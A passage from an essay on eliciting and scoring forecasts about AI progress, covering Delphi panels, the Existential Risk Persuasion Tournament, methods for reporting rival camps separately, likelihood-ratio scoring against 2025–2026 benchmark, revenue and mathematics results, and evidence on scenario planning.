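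Becker, Brackbill and Centola reached the opposite conclusion in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). In their online experiment, estimates reliably improved when everyone in a network had about equal influence, and got worse when one central person had much more influence than the rest. Their explanation was that accurate people tend to revise less, so the others move toward them. Suppose the truth is 200, one person says 180 and two say 60, for an average of 100. If the first person moves a tenth of the way to the average and the others move half the way, the answers become 172, 80 and 80, and the average rises to about 111.

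Lorenz and colleagues' groups also had no central person, so the shape of the network can't be the whole explanation. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that its effect depended on how the first answers were spread. Groups did better with some people carrying more weight when a few extreme guesses pulled the average far from the rest, and better with equal influence when the answers were spread more evenly around their average. Almaatouq and colleagues classify Delphi as a fairly equal form of influence, so its feedback should help more when the first answers are spread this evenly.

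These experiments asked for positive numbers that the researchers already knew, which leaves out most of what makes a dispute about AI hard to settle. The helpful mechanism works only if stubborn people are more accurate. That is plausible for murder statistics, since someone who has seen the figure will stick to it. For the date of strong AGI, the most stubborn people may just be the most committed, and nobody can check their answers for years. Even if feedback brought the average closer to the truth, it would still shrink the gap between the camps.

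### The record on accuracy

Harold Sackman, a psychologist at RAND, where Delphi was invented, concluded in *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that more rigorous questionnaires should replace it. He objected, among other things, that organisers had no repeatable method for choosing "experts", that they did not test their questions first, and that the procedure manipulated people through group suggestion.

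Later experiments were more favorable to Delphi as a way of getting one accurate answer. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, found that Delphi groups did better than a simple statistical combination of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two, and about the same in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one, and about the same in two. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 12 to 2 only about 1% of the time, but one as uneven as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. The first result is therefore fairly solid, although the count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. The second is only suggestive. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

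Using Delphi is therefore reasonable for an organiser who wants one forecast of data-centre capacity. But none of these counts measured whether people with different views still gave different answers at the end.

### Four months of argument about extinction

Discussion does not always produce agreement, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is an example. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, with questions about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, diseases and other causes. The participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the results with the Institute.

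The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, where superforecasters and experts had to deal with each other's arguments. In the last stage, each team read another team's written case, and its members gave their final forecasts.

The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and encouraged people to share what they knew by offering prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions about the distant future, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will say.

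In the tournament described in Karger's working paper *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), the median expert finished with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. The paper reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" during the tournament, so the gap must have been about as wide at the start. An adversarial collaboration on AI risk the following year also ended with its two camps far apart.

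In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners. They think people looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where the result was unlikely to embarrass them. Two findings fit this explanation. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

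A more charitable explanation is that many participants had heard the main arguments before they arrived. Even a reasonable person has no reason to change their view on hearing an argument they have already taken into account. The tournament's results can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the organisers had no way of knowing which arguments were new to whom.

RAND's panels converged, while these forecasters did not. The exercises differed in several ways, but the most important is probably how committed participants were to their answers. RAND's subjects often answered general-knowledge questions in which they had no stake, and a colleague's number was as good a guide as their own. The tournament's participants had views about AI that they could defend. Mulgrave and Ducanis saw a mild version of this contrast. In the second round, their dogmatic students were less likely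 to change answers about schools, which they knew well, than answers about unfamiliar subjects.

If this is right, feedback is unlikely to convert the leading advocates of a view. But members who lean toward a view without having thought much about the particular question will drift toward the median, and they may be most of the panel. The organiser will then see a large undecided middle with a few extremists on either side, even if the first answers showed two sizeable camps.

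### Procedures that keep disagreement visible

#### Private answers first

The simplest way to avoid pressing members into agreement is to collect everyone's answers before anyone sees anyone else's, and to use those answers as the main data for comparing views. Revised answers are worth collecting too, since a good argument ought to change minds, but the organiser should store them separately and score both sets. The discussion has succeeded if the revised answers score better and the gap between the camps remains.

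Members can still discuss what a question means before they answer it, as long as nobody says what number they would give.

First answers on a standing panel are never quite independent, because members can read the published reports on earlier surveys. An organiser who repeats a question can ask members whether they remember the last result, and compare the answers of those who do and those who don't.

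#### Reasons before numbers

Dalkey and colleagues' experiment suggests that facts make people more accurate, while the false-feedback experiment shows that numbers alone can change people's answers. Scheibe and colleagues worked so fast that most of their feedback was histograms, and they thought such feedback could force an irrational and perhaps temporary consensus. In a further review in 2001, Rowe and Wright recommended giving the panel everyone's reasons along with the median.

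For a panel with rival views, the organiser can go further and withhold the group's forecasts at first. After answering privately, members would read the best reasons for a high forecast and for a low one, at equal length and with no indication of how many people hold each position. They would revise their answers before seeing the distribution of forecasts, and could then revise again. The first revision measures the effect of the arguments and the second the effect of other people's numbers.

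People also change their answers just by thinking again, which is why Lorenz and colleagues had some groups answer five times without any feedback. An organiser can do the same by giving a random part of each camp nothing to read between rounds. This adds a round, and busy experts drop out of long exercises.

#### Stopping when the answers are stable

Many Delphi organisers stop once the interquartile range is narrow enough, so the panel has to agree before it can finish. Scheibe and colleagues proposed stopping when the distribution of answers stops changing, whatever its shape, so that a panel can finish with two opposed camps.

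Their measure compares the number of people who chose each rating in successive rounds. For the goal of safety, the differences between the first two rounds added up to 12. Each person who moved is counted twice, once in the old rating and once in the new one, so the net change was six people out of 21, or 29%. Between the second and third rounds it was two people, or 10%. They set the threshold at 15% because about that share of people moved between rounds even when they already held the most common answer. By the third round, eight of the nine goals had met it.

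The threshold is a rule of thumb from one class, and with 21 people it allows three to change their answers. The measure also does not detect people who swap places. If five members go from 10% to 70% and five others go from 70% to 10%, the distribution stays the same although ten people have changed their minds. A panel that tracks individuals should count these changes too. To use the measure on probabilities, the organiser first has to group the answers into bands, for example of ten points.

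#### Reporting clusters

The organiser should report the results from the first example's panel like this: "Ten members said between 5% and 15%, ten said between 65% and 75%, and nobody said anything in between." This avoids suggesting that the panel expects a 40% chance. The organiser can add the main reasons each cluster gave, which will usually show whether the gap has a mundane cause, such as members reading the question in two different ways.

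Turoff's policy Delphi goes further in this direction. He proposed it around 1970 for questions on which experts and interest groups disagree, to bring out the strongest opposing positions and the arguments for each, leaving the decision to someone else. Panelists rate how desirable and feasible each proposal is and how important each argument is, and the organiser asks them to reconsider the items that divide them most.

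Irene Jillson ran a panel on American drug policy and reported the answers of self-described policy experts and non-experts separately. 70% of the experts said patients who enter treatment should have to stay for a minimum time, while 77% of the non-experts said they should not. If the two groups were about the same size, the combined figure would have been close to 46% in favour, and readers might have concluded that everyone was unsure. A panel on AI progress would report the answers of the rival camps separately in the same way.

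#### The IDEA protocol

Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues in Australia developed the IDEA protocol, a shorter procedure that also collects answers privately. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research the question and answer it privately. They then see everyone's answers without names and discuss the differences, usually with a facilitator who asks for evidence and for reasons why an answer might be wrong. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the organiser combines these mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

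This method takes only two rounds, and members can question one another directly in open discussion, which is harder to do through written summaries. But members see one another's estimates before they talk, and the last step still produces a single figure. A panel comparing views could keep the first three steps, show the reasons before the estimates, and replace the last step with a separate average for each camp.

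#### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal methods for questions that will take decades to resolve. In the usual form, the organiser divides forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median. If the groups are alike and everyone in them is trying to be right, the best prediction of the other group's median is the answer the evidence supports.

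Paying panellists to predict the other group's median can hide their own views when the groups disagree. Suppose Ann thinks a catastrophe has a 25% chance but expects the other group's median to be 5%. If the organiser asks for one number and pays her for matching that median, she earns most by answering 5%, and the data won't include her own opinion. The organiser should therefore ask for both numbers and base the reward on her prediction of the median.

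The second number is useful in itself. If Ann guesses 5% and the other camp's median is 0.1%, she has misjudged how far apart they are, as the most worried participants in the tournament did. After collecting the first private answers, the organiser can show each camp its mistake and ask both to explain the difference before the next round.

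## Scoring the views as questions resolve

An organiser who has kept each view's signed predictions and the panel's first private answers can start keeping score when the first question resolves. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before any question resolves, record the probability each view gives to every possible answer. For a quantity, fix bands in advance, such as under 3 hours, 3 to 6 hours and over 6 hours, because a median doesn't show how likely a view made the figure that turned up.
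2. When a result arrives, multiply the running odds between the views by its likelihood ratio.
3. Count questions that share a cause as fewer than their number.
4. Repeat the calculation from several starting odds and publish every result, since readers begin with different opinions about which view is right.

### One Olympiad medal and three benchmarks

In the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, participants forecast the year when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve, reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

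If each group's forecast stands for a view, the likelihood ratio is 8.6 / 2.3 ≈ 3.7 in favour of the experts. A starting weight of 20% on the experts' view would rise to 48%, 50% to 79%, and 80% to 94%. The ratio only shows which forecast was less wrong. Both groups were badly surprised, with logarithmic penalties of 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the superforecasters.

Three other AI questions resolved in the same direction, on scores for MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores AI reached, and the superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' are 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. Multiplying these by the ratio from the earlier question gives odds of about 65 to 1.

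That figure is too high, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. A rule of thumb from survey sampling gives a rough discount. If n questions have an average correlation of r once a view is taken as given, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. With four questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.6 questions. The average ratio here (the geometric mean) is 2.84, and 2.84 to the power 1.6 is 5.3. The table shows the final weight on the experts' view under three assumptions about the overlap.

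| Starting weight on the experts' view | Complete overlap (ratio 2.8) | Correlation of 0.5 (ratio 5.3) | No overlap (ratio 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 57% | 94% |
| 50% | 74% | 84% | 98% |
| 80% | 92% | 95% | Over 99% |

Nobody knows the true correlation, so the organiser should publish the whole table. A sceptical reader who thinks the questions overlapped completely ends at 41% and can reasonably still side with the superforecasters.

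On the tournament's climate questions, the superforecasters were closer than the domain experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, but were closer only on AI. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. An organiser should therefore keep separate odds for each subject.

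Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. A panel can score both rules alongside the rival views, since they take almost no effort to apply and no one has to sign off on them. The odds between the two camps show only which camp did better, so they would not reveal that the trend rule had beaten both.

The Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-run risks, so the Olympiad result is no reason to adopt the experts' higher probability of extinction. The tournament's next informative question on AI may be whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would multiply the odds favoring the experts' view by 9, while a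 no would lower them by less than a tenth.

### What resolved in 2025 and 2026

Todd's review compares forecasts with results up to October 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, has done the same for a 2025 survey by the website AI Digest. Most of the survey's 421 respondents came through the site's newsletter and social media. The table combines Todd's and Epoch AI's figures with LEAP's.

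| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% at the end of 2030 (LEAP experts) | 94% by September 2026 | Murphy and colleagues; Todd |
| FrontierMath | 40% at the end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% at the end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% at the end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 82% | Epoch AI |
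| Length of software task AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion at the end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
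| Share of work that AI assists | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Todd |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% at the end of 2025 (AI Digest) | About 0.6% | Epoch AI |

Most of the forecasts that missed on capability and revenue were too low. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence by 2030 was a serious possibility, and so had a stake in this result. But the review also reports that two of Todd's own five formal forecasts missed, both because they were much too slow.

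The 5.7% figure for work is less surprising than it looks. LEAP's organisers had told panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, a figure from an early version of a study. A later version put the share for November 2024 at 4.1%. A forecast of 4% therefore meant that use would double. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, use grew by about 40%, more slowly than the panel expected. An organiser who scores forecasts against a revised series should also record the growth rate each forecaster had in mind.

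LEAP's question about task length had a timing problem. The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and LEAP told panelists that the longest task was 1.5 hours. METR published the 3.1-hour result on May 8, so people who answered in the last three days could have known it. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. These medians were so close that the result could hardly have favoured one group over another, even if METR had published it after the survey closed.

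Some questions also become impossible to resolve. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of four kinds of risk. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise, and it did. The question about persuasion never resolved, because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. Designers should prefer outcomes that the people concerned can't redefine.

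### Whether the results favour the fast view

The misses in the table count against anyone who expected AI's abilities to grow slowly. They are weaker evidence that AI will soon transform the world, because that "fast" view also includes claims about AI research and the economy, which the results bear on much less.

The evidence on capabilities is strong but narrower than the number of surprises suggests. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend did last, and the high scores in mathematics and programming and the longer software tasks largely followed from this, so an organiser should count them as one or two results.

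Some people who hold the slower view still expect capabilities to grow quickly. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These respondents gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected such machines later, but the two groups scored about equally well, with the later group slightly ahead by a margin that chance could explain. Epoch AI's explanation is that a person can expect benchmark scores to soar and still expect a long wait for such machines, because the scores are weak evidence of usefulness. It gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that the wait will last several decades. Erdil's view and Lifland's might imply the same probability on a question about FrontierMath, in which case the result would not change the odds between them.

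Almost no questions about how much AI speeds up AI research have resolved. The best score on RE-Bench was 1.13 at the end of 2025, where 1 is the human expert standard, and the median forecast had been 1.1. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's tasks are clean and give quick feedback, unlike research on a large company's code. Forecasters in METR's study had already said that such a result would barely change their views.

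Todd reports that AI has had no large effect on output or employment, as most forecasters had expected. This result doesn't favor the slow view, because the *AI 2027* team and the proponents of *AI as Normal Technology* had agreed that the world would look much the same until early 2029. Both gave the outcome a high probability, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. In January 2028, LEAP will compare the number of jobs in 16 American occupations, from software developers and lawyers to electricians and nurses, with the number in January 2025. That date is also within the period for which the two sides made the same prediction.

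Of the economic results, revenue is the strongest evidence against the slow view. It reached almost twice the AI Digest median in a year, even though the respondents were unusually optimistic about AI. Part of the miss came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8 times. Customers who pay that much are adopting AI quickly in at least one sense. However, even $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's output, and a company can pay for AI long before it reorganises its work around it. Without a revenue forecast endorsed by Narayanan and Kapoor, we can't tell how unlikely this growth was under their view.

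"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events. This is one of the paper's few specific predictions, and it is now close to a test. The best specialised systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, and Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. AI would have to beat the human teams by a wide margin, not just match them, to contradict the prediction. Since the paper gives neither a date nor a margin, the two sides could disagree about whether the same results had refuted it.

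#### Why early results lean one way

Many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain year. They can resolve yes early but can't resolve no until the year is over, so a count of resolved questions is biased towards the fast view while any remain open.

Suppose a panel has ten such questions with a deadline of 2030. The fast view gives each event a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2026, the slow view gives 5%, and the questions are independent. By then, two events have happened, which together favour the fast view by 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. Each of the eight that have not happened favours the slow view by 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19 to 1, or about 4 to 1 together. The correct odds are therefore about 4 to 1 in favour of the fast view, and counting only the events that happened would overstate them by a factor of about 4.

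The organiser needs each view's probability for the end of every year and should score all open questions on the same day. This wasn't possible in reviews written in 2026, because most forecasters had given figures for only two or three dates.

### Benchmarks near their ceiling

LEAP's question about FrontierMath scores separated views well in 2025. When LEAP first asked it, the best score was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, the median member of the public expected 50%, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. The best score had passed 90% by September 2026, but the question stays open until January 2031, with an intermediate date in January 2028. Anyone asked today would forecast a score above 90% on both dates, whatever their view of AI progress. In the summer of 2025, someone who expected fast progress might have given a 30% chance to a score of 90% by the end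 of 2026, and someone who expected slow progress 3%, a ratio of 10. If both now give a 99% chance to such a score in 2028, the ratio is 1 and the question no longer separates their views.

A ceiling also hides differences among the forecasters who were right. AI that can only just solve the problems and AI far beyond them both score about 95%, so the result supports both forecasts over one of slow progress but can't distinguish between them.

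Faults in the test also begin to matter when scores are close to the maximum. Epoch AI cites analyses that found errors in 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, and reports that all the models it has run have together solved only 87% of the benchmark. The median forecast of 88% and the outcome of 80.9% are both high enough that a few faulty tasks can decide whose forecast was closer.

Percentage points also distort the comparison at low scores. Todd had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, and so forecast too little growth from low scores.

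When AI scores on a benchmark are close to the maximum, a designer can replace it with a measure that has no maximum, such as the length of task AI can complete, or with a harder set of problems. LEAP's organisers had excluded FrontierMath's hardest tier, whose problems take specialists weeks or months, because Epoch AI was still adding it. They were right not to change the question afterwards, since the forecasts were for the original set. A new question on the hardest tier needs new forecasts, and the designer should check that a low score is still reasonably likely under at least one view.

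### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that LEAP's experts, asked in August and September 2025, gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd himself estimated a 7% chance by December 2027. In the summer of 2026, Alexander writes, the best human and AI forecasters put the chance for that year at 5%.

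On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and that a computer checked the proof in the language Lean. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof filled more than 250,000 pages and came with millions of lines of Lean code.

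These are the most striking AI results of the year, but they barely separate LEAP's groups, because experts of every kind, superforecasters and the public had given much the same forecasts. If two groups both said 10%, each takes the same logarithmic penalty of 2.3, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds between them don't change. The results do show that the whole panel expected too little progress. To record that, the organiser can include another entry in the comparison from the start, such as the trend rule or a deliberately vague view that gives every outcome a moderate chance. If a vague view had given 30%, the proofs would have tripled its odds against either group, and the panel would know that it lacked a good account of progress in mathematics.

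The result does separate individual experts. A quarter of them had given the event at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter had given it 10% or less, so a yes favours the first quarter over the second by at least 5 to 1.

Their written reasons help show what the first quarter got right. Many high forecasters thought that better language models combined with tools such as Lean would be enough, while low forecasters often said that AI would need a new architecture or a kind of creativity it lacked. The proofs are strong evidence against the claim that AI couldn't do this kind of mathematics soon. High forecasters also cited the head of Google DeepMind, who thought in January 2025 that the company and its partners could solve one of the problems within 18 months. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and a different company solved it after 20 months.

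Other low forecasts were based on the prize rules rather than on AI's abilities. The rules require at least two years between publication and any award, and many low forecasters said this made the 2027 and 2030 dates nearly impossible. They seem to have been forecasting whether an award would be made by those dates. Scoring them as sceptics about AI would penalise them for how they read the question.

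The same two proofs could produce a yes or a no depending on the criteria:

| What the question requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI solves a problem or substantially assists (LEAP's wording) | Met by either proof |
| AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof (Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024)) | Not met. Alpöge worked with Claude on one proof, and journals take time |
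| The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize | Not met, and impossible before late 2028 under the two-year rule |

Metaculus's 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 under the strict wording. That date isn't comparable with LEAP's percentages, which describe a different event. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute won't pay the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, however thoroughly a computer has checked it. Nobody knows how long it will take to understand 250,000 pages, so a question that resolved only when the prize was paid would mostly measure how quickly mathematicians can work through the proof.

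## Whether scenario exercises have improved forecasts

Planners often work with detailed accounts of several possible futures instead of separate questions. They write or read these accounts and think through how each future might come about. Supporters of these scenario exercises say they make forecasts more accurate, widen people's thinking, reduce overconfidence, and improve decisions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an exercise may improve decisions without improving forecasts. For example, a manager who has imagined a long port strike may sensibly buy spare stock but also come away thinking that strikes are more common than they are.

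### Accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock described the best-known experiments in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics and sorted the experts by how they thought. The "foxes", who drew on many smaller ideas, forecast better than the "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea.

In two scenario experiments, one about Canada and one about Japan, people judged the chances of several possible futures, such as the secession of Quebec. After participants imagined in detail how each future might come about, they gave higher probabilities to the more dramatic ones. They didn't lower their probabilities for the others enough to compensate, so the totals exceeded 100%, even though only one of the futures could happen. The exercise affected foxes most because they found something plausible in each story, while hedgehogs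 could dismiss stories that didn't fit their big idea.

Rescaling the answers to add up to 100% doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a fox gives 50% to no change, 30% to reform and 20% to a break-up before the exercise, and 60%, 45% and 35% after it. Dividing each of the later answers by their total of 140% gives 43%, 32% and 25%. The exercise has moved probability from the most likely future to the other two, although the fox has learned nothing new about Canada. If Canada then stays as it is, the fox's logarithmic penalty is 0.85 instead of 0.69.

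Foxes' openness usually helps them. According to Collins's book review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who had been surprised by a result changed their minds by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by only 19%. But an imagined future feels like evidence even though it isn't. As with the conjunction fallacy, a good causal story makes an outcome easier to believe.

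*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found that training people to use scenarios made their forecasts slightly more accurate. In the experiment, 1,593 volunteers were randomly assigned to 45 minutes of scenario training, 45 minutes of probability training, or no training. They then forecast world events for most of a year, during which 85 questions closed. Probability training improved accuracy more than scenario training did (p = 0.026).

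The table shows average Brier scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Each figure is a simple average of the scores for people who worked alone, people who saw the crowd's forecasts, and people in teams. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the numbers are twice as large as they would be on LEAP's scale.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
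|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario training | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability training | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training reduced forecasting error by about 9% in the first week and hardly at all afterwards, perhaps because it helped people think of possibilities before much news had arrived. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from scenarios. The course taught people to generate more possible futures, but also to use decision trees, avoid predicting too much change, and keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. The last two lessons address errors people made in Tetlock's experiments. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept the probability training and dropped the scenario training.

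These questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so the result provides little evidence on whether a scenario about 2030 would improve a forecast for 2030.

#### Acting out a conflict

Role-play has a better record on one kind of question, what the parties to a conflict will decide. In 2002 Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, compared several methods of predicting the outcomes of six conflicts. People using unaided judgment chose the right outcome 28% of the time, and game theorists 37%. When groups acted out the parts and negotiated, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time.

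Green and Scott Armstrong later tested whether people need to act out a conflict to predict its outcome or can just imagine it. They asked people to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict its decision. Across nine conflicts, postgraduate students at a naval college were right 31% of the time and second-year university students 33%, while guessing would have scored 28%. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. Thinking through another party's position, which is close to what people do in a scenario exercise, barely improved accuracy.

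A panel could use role-play to forecast how a government and an AI company would settle a dispute over a model's release. Role-play is of little use for forecasting the model's capabilities, which don't depend on negotiation among a few parties.

### Confidence and open-mindedness

In 1993, Paul Schoemaker published experiments in which people gave ranges for uncertain quantities with and without scenarios. The scenarios generally led them to give wider ranges, which he considered a benefit because people's ranges are usually too narrow. He thought scenarios use one bias to offset another, because a coherent story makes an unlikely future believable, and that belief counters people's overconfidence in the future they expected.

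Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek reported in 1996 that reading scenarios tended to make people feel more confident about their forecasts, even when the scenarios conflicted and led them to give wider ranges. An organiser who asks only how confident people feel could therefore conclude that an exercise had made them overconfident, while one who asks only for ranges could conclude the opposite.

A wider range is an improvement only if it contains the truth about as often as it should. If forecasters give their 25th and 75th percentiles, about half of the true values should fall between them. If 30% do before a scenario exercise and 45% do afterwards, the exercise has reduced overconfidence, but if the share rises from 50% to 80%, it has made well-calibrated forecasts too wide. Checking this requires questions whose answers become known, which most studies of scenario planning haven't used.

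Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments in which practising transport specialists judged long-range investments before and after considering scenarios. The exercise did not consistently raise or lower their confidence. Their judgment of an investment rose or fell depending on how useful it would be in the scenario they had considered. This is a sensible way to learn about an investment, but it also lets whoever picks the scenarios push the experts' judgments in either direction.

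### Decisions

Phadnis and colleagues also found that the experts tended to prefer more flexible investments after considering several scenarios. Flexibility is usually valuable when the future is uncertain, so this is some evidence that the scenarios improved their decisions, though nobody has followed up to see whether the flexible choices paid off.

Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) tested scenario planning on management students. Those who went through the full process were less susceptible to framing, here the tendency to choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or as losses, and scored higher on the study's measure of decision quality. But classroom decisions have no later results to judge them by, and resisting framing is a different skill from forecasting.

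Companies and governments more often rely on success stories, especially that of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners had considered a sharp rise in oil prices before one occurred in 1973. Shell may well have benefited, but the case has no comparison group, and few people publish accounts of scenarios that prepared a company for events that never happened.

A scenario can improve a decision even when it makes a forecast worse. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and would cost $100 million, and a $1 million precaution would prevent it. A planner who has never thought of the disaster won't buy the precaution, but one who has imagined it vividly and thinks the chance is 15% will correctly buy it. The second planner would also buy the precaution at $10 million, which would be a mistake because the expected loss is only $5 million. The inflated probability harms the planner's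 decision only when the precaution costs between $5 million and $15 million, but it always harms a panel that compares views by their probabilities.

### Technology forecasts since the 1960s

Several researchers have counted how many old technology forecasts came true. People sometimes cite these studies as evidence about scenarios, but none of them tested scenarios.

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they called very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) scored the list and found that fewer than half had arrived in time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had. He did not score the book's scenarios.

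Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) compared the accuracy of published technology forecasts by method. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Carie Mullins, a co-author, extended this work to long-range forecasts in 2018. The same year, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti scored 1990s forecasts of what military technology would be like in 2020. They judged the forecasts quite accurate overall, and significantly more accurate about gathering and processing information than about weapons' physical effects.

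The largest early exercise was a 1964 RAND study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, who used Delphi to ask 82 respondents about subjects such as automation, space travel and scientific breakthroughs over the next 50 years. No one has scored its forecasts cleanly. Many items were too vague to judge, such as "economically useful" desalination of sea water, and the panel gave dates without probabilities for most items. In 1970 Robert Ament compared its dates with those of a 1969 panel, but this measured agreement between the panels, not accuracy.

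In two of these studies, Albright's and Kott and Perconti's, forecasts about computing and information did better than other forecasts, which is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI. But to learn whether writing scenarios helps, researchers would have to compare forecasters who wrote scenarios with similar forecasters who didn't.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and OpenAI hired him a year later. The scenario describes each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn. The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the publication date could take the scenario for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period.

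The most systematic outside grading, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), sorted its predictions for the first three years:

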